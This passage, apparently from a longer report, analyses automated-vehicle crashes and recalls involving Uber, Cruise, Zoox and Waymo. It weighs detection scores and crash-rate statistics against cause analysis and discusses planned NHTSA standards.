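Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path and usually treated her as stationary. If the label then stayed the same for a moment, the software assumed she was moving along the next lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Neither prediction placed her in the car's path until it was too late.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's data shows that the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking 2.5 seconds before impact. It was then about 47 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

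The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the car could not stop in time within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alarm and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Uber's system had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, that braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements.

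The NTSB named the human operator's inattention, rather than any of this, as the probable cause. She was supposed to supervise the car but was looking down towards her phone from six seconds until one second before impact. The NTSB also cited Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture.

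Detection scores would have revealed at most part of the problem. A score that ignores class labels would have been excellent, because the car detected the pedestrian early and kept detecting her. Average precision for pedestrians would have counted her as a miss in every frame, provided that the test set contained people pushing bicycles. But because average precision scores each frame separately, it would not have revealed that a change of label erased the tracking history. Analysts working through the tracker's failure modes could have found this by asking what happens when a label changes.

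Uber also knew that pedestrians jaywalk. It trained its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Yet the software could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk. The specification was insufficient, and a larger test set would not have corrected it.

The NTSB's explanation for the missing pedestrian label, that she was crossing away from a crosswalk, is less convincing. According to its own description of the software, crosswalks affected the path predicted for someone already labelled a pedestrian, not the choice of label. The report therefore explains the wrong path much better than the wrong label. The bicycle at her side is an obvious candidate for the triggering condition, but the investigation did not establish that it was.

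Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when its label changed, accounted for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. It also made Volvo's emergency braking available, put two people in each test car and set up a safety department. In Uber's own simulation, the new software labelled the woman correctly and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

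### A person on the ground beside the car

In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi dragged the person and probably worsened their injuries, as Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) recount in *Rise of the machines*. Cruise stopped its driverless operations that month, and NHTSA later announced a consent order because the company had not fully reported the crash. The incomplete reporting was a failure of company practice, separate from any error in the car's software. It also makes the rest of the public record less reliable, because recall filings contain only what companies disclose.

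A recall by Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, documents a related hazard in more detail. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox vehicle in San Francisco and fell right beside it. The vehicle then started to move but did not touch the rider. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), Zoox states that a stopped or very slow vehicle may lose track of a person lying at certain places immediately next to it, and may drive off. Zoox paused its driverless fleet and updated the software within two weeks. It reports that it confirmed the root cause but does not disclose it. The cause could lie in the sensors' view, the training data or the tracker.

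This is the clearest perception error among these cases, and an ordinary score would probably not have revealed it. People lying against the side of a stopped car are so rare in recorded traffic that missing all of them would hardly change recall.

Danger-weighted scores can also fail here. EPSM, the metric from Tübingen, estimates injuries from impact speed. At close to zero speed, its formula gives a 40-year-old pedestrian about a 14 percent probability of death or serious injury, and EPSM counts this as no harm to the person. But the formula describes people hit by a car, and a car moving at walking pace can kill someone under its wheels.

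### School buses: a fix that did not end the violations

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped for such a bus in Atlanta, then drove around its front and along its side while children were getting off. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

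Waymo explained the behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The features each had a sensible purpose but together produced a violation, and system-theoretic process analysis is designed to find this kind of interaction.

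The cars had stopped or were stopping for the buses, so a detection score could have been perfect. A planner-based metric such as PKL would not have revealed the error either, because the planner would have made the same mistake if it had been given the true objects.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025. It linked 12 traffic citations to the behaviour, but no collisions. On 12 January 2026, however, another Waymo car passed a school bus that was picking up children in Austin. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove on.

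To a bystander, this incident looked like the earlier violations, but the software change that Waymo had corrected does not explain it. The question suggests that the software was unsure about the signals. If so, the car's fallback for uncertainty worked until the human assistant gave the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the preliminary account does not include what the perception component reported or why the assistant made the mistake.

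In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools had documented six. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. The causes of the later incidents are still unknown.

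### Flood water, smoke and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected potentially impassable water and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept the car away (The Washington Times, 2026), but nobody was hurt.

The software therefore detected the hazard but responded inadequately. Waymo does not explain why. Engineers may have programmed the software to slow down rather than stop on faster roads, which would be a specification error. Or the software may have underestimated the water's depth, which would be a perception error. Neither error would lower a score that measures only whether the software detects water.

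As a first remedy, Waymo restricted the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. This reduces the risk without correcting the cause, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

Two months later, Zoox issued a recall after one of its empty vehicles entered a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox states that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". Zoox says the new software enhances an existing ability to detect smoke, but does not say whether the vehicle failed to detect the smoke or detected it and drove on. Zoox found no similar events and updated all 105 vehicles.

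Standard detection benchmarks are little use here because they score boxes around objects, and smoke has no clear edges to draw a box around. Smoke is not one of the ten nuScenes classes. A guide-word analysis would be more likely to reveal the problem. The CV-HAZOP list treats the medium that light travels through as a separate part of the system, so analysts have to consider what happens when it is no longer clear.

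In a third recall, Waymo cars drove into construction zones on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This leaves open whether planning, perception or both failed. Waymo reports that its cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp-closure signs, which points to a perception failure there. In the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo stopped or restricted freeway driving while it changed the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down in uncertain cases.

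Five of the Phoenix events happened on one day in April, and seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area on one day in May. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same place, so their miles are not independent trials.

### Sixty-eight percent fewer crashes

The evidence so far consists of individual failures, which cannot show whether automated cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, instead compared crash rates in a preprint posted in July 2026.

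The main difficulty was that the two groups report crashes differently. During the study period, companies had to report even trivial contacts involving an automated car, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes. The team reduced 1,692 company reports to 977 separate incidents and excluded those that were not crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened under manual control. They read the remaining 736 descriptions and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of the events to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors.

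Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a comparison. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crashes in 222 billion miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the human rate of 4.06. The second column of this table applies the human rates to Waymo's mileage.

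| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 203 | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 74 | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Running into the vehicle ahead | 22 | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 4.2 | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 2.5 | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 1.1 | 0 | not meaningful |

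The third row is the best argument for outcome statistics. PointPillars' miss rate was not enough to determine how often a car would hit a stopped vehicle, because nobody knew how the misses clustered. Waymo's cars ran into a vehicle ahead twice in probably about two to three million hours of city driving. Counting collisions directly does not require assuming that frames are independent, and it also covers planning errors and causes that nobody has listed.

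The evidence is much weaker for pedestrians and cyclists, the main concern of perception research. Both intervals include 1, so Waymo could be better or worse than human drivers. The absence of deaths means little because a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a one in three chance of recording none.

The comparison has other limits. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, although the team counted every "maybe" against Waymo. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, so Waymo may have done more of its driving on slow streets. About half the Waymo vehicles that crashed were empty, so fewer people could have been injured.

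Results also varied by city, with Waymo's crash rate 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Austin had only two Waymo crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that differences in police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. The study's injury data support this, because Waymo's rate for injury crashes, which people report more reliably, was about 76 percent lower in San Francisco and 81 percent lower in Phoenix. These figures are based on only five and seven Waymo crashes, respectively, but they suggest that San Francisco's police records omit many minor human crashes.

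The average crash rate of human drivers is also a low standard, because it includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues caution that a rate below this average does not by itself make a deployment "safe".

### Does a good record make causes less important?

The argument for relying on outcomes is serious. Safety assurance exists to prevent harm, and crash counts measure harm more directly than a detection score or a safety case does. If a fleet has a third of the human crash rate, keeping it off the road until engineers can explain every failure may lead to more injuries than it prevents. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record.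 The January incident in Austin illustrates his point, since five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

But even correct crash rates can hide a dangerous pattern. The faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about nine weeks. At two million miles a week and the crash rate from the IIHS study, Waymo's fleet would have had about 23 police-reportable crashes in that time. If one of the violations had killed a child, the total would have been 24. Chance alone typically moves such a count by about five, so the increase would not have stood out. The actual violations caused no collisions, so they did not affect the crash rate.

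The flood recall is similar. Waymo dates the affected systems from March 2022, and about 98 percent of the miles in the IIHS study come from 2023 and 2024. The study therefore probably covers many cars that would have driven into deep water but encountered it too rarely to affect the low average crash rate.

A crash record also covers only the software and roads in use when the data were collected. The IIHS data end eight months before the release that caused the school-bus violations, and they exclude the freeways where cars later entered construction zones. New software or new roads can bring new failures, which show up in the crash rate only after people have been hurt. Uber's record before the Tempe crash gave no clear warning either. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car.

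No useful crash rate is available for most companies. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate one, and Zoox had only 105 vehicles on public roads when it recalled them.

The school bus violations also show a weakness of cause analysis. Waymo found a specific cause, corrected it and tested the correction, yet violations continued. An engineer who examined only the software change could reasonably have concluded that the problem was solved. Only a count of later incidents showed that there were other causes or that the correction was incomplete. Counting outcomes can therefore test a causal explanation, as long as the count includes violations and near misses as well as crashes.

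Waymo addresses known causes of failure even though it claims a better safety record than human drivers. In Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer claims twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, and announces the recall in the same statement. Before deciding on the recall, the company's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. This seems the right way to use a benchmark, since it can help decide how urgent a problem is but does not excuse leaving a known cause in place.

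Each side is therefore right about a different decision. A good crash record is strong evidence for letting a fleet keep operating on similar roads. It provides little evidence that the fleet can handle a particular rare situation safely, and it doesn't show how to correct a failure there.

### The planned US standards

When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019, NHTSA had no required performance standard for automated driving, and its guidance provided no way to evaluate a system. Seven years later, NHTSA is preparing its first such standard. It plans to ask the public how to assess automated vehicles and expects to define "behavioral competencies", driving tasks that a vehicle must perform well in objective, repeatable tests. It also wants to identify metrics that predict and track safety outcomes.

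The plan is at an early stage. On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standard (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the regulator wants to complete its competency standards before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The consortium's three years end about six months after that. NHTSA's October 2026 proposal for automated vehicles concerns their lamps, not how they drive (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026).

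Competency tests would address some of the failures described above. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders, including failures to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. A track test could check whether a vehicle stops for each of these. A mandatory school-bus test after every software release might have caught the August 2025 change before it reached the road.

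But such a test checks behaviour only in situations its designers thought to include. The company does not have to explain why a vehicle passes or fails, and a vehicle that passes with one bus in good light may fail with another at dusk. The January incident would be especially hard to reproduce because it depended on a remote assistant's answer.

Outcome metrics would help the statistical side more if NHTSA also required companies to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues ask for monthly mileage by location, because without it nobody can repeat their comparison for any company but Waymo. They also think their method will be unsustainable as fleets grow, because it requires reading every crash description.

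The US Department of Transportation has made the proposal closest to cause analysis. In July 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing. A safety management system requires a company to look for hazards and check its safeguards, which Uber had failed to do before the Tempe crash. The company would not necessarily have to publish the results. NHTSA's recall form already asks for the cause of each defect, and insisting that companies fill it in would be a simpler first step.
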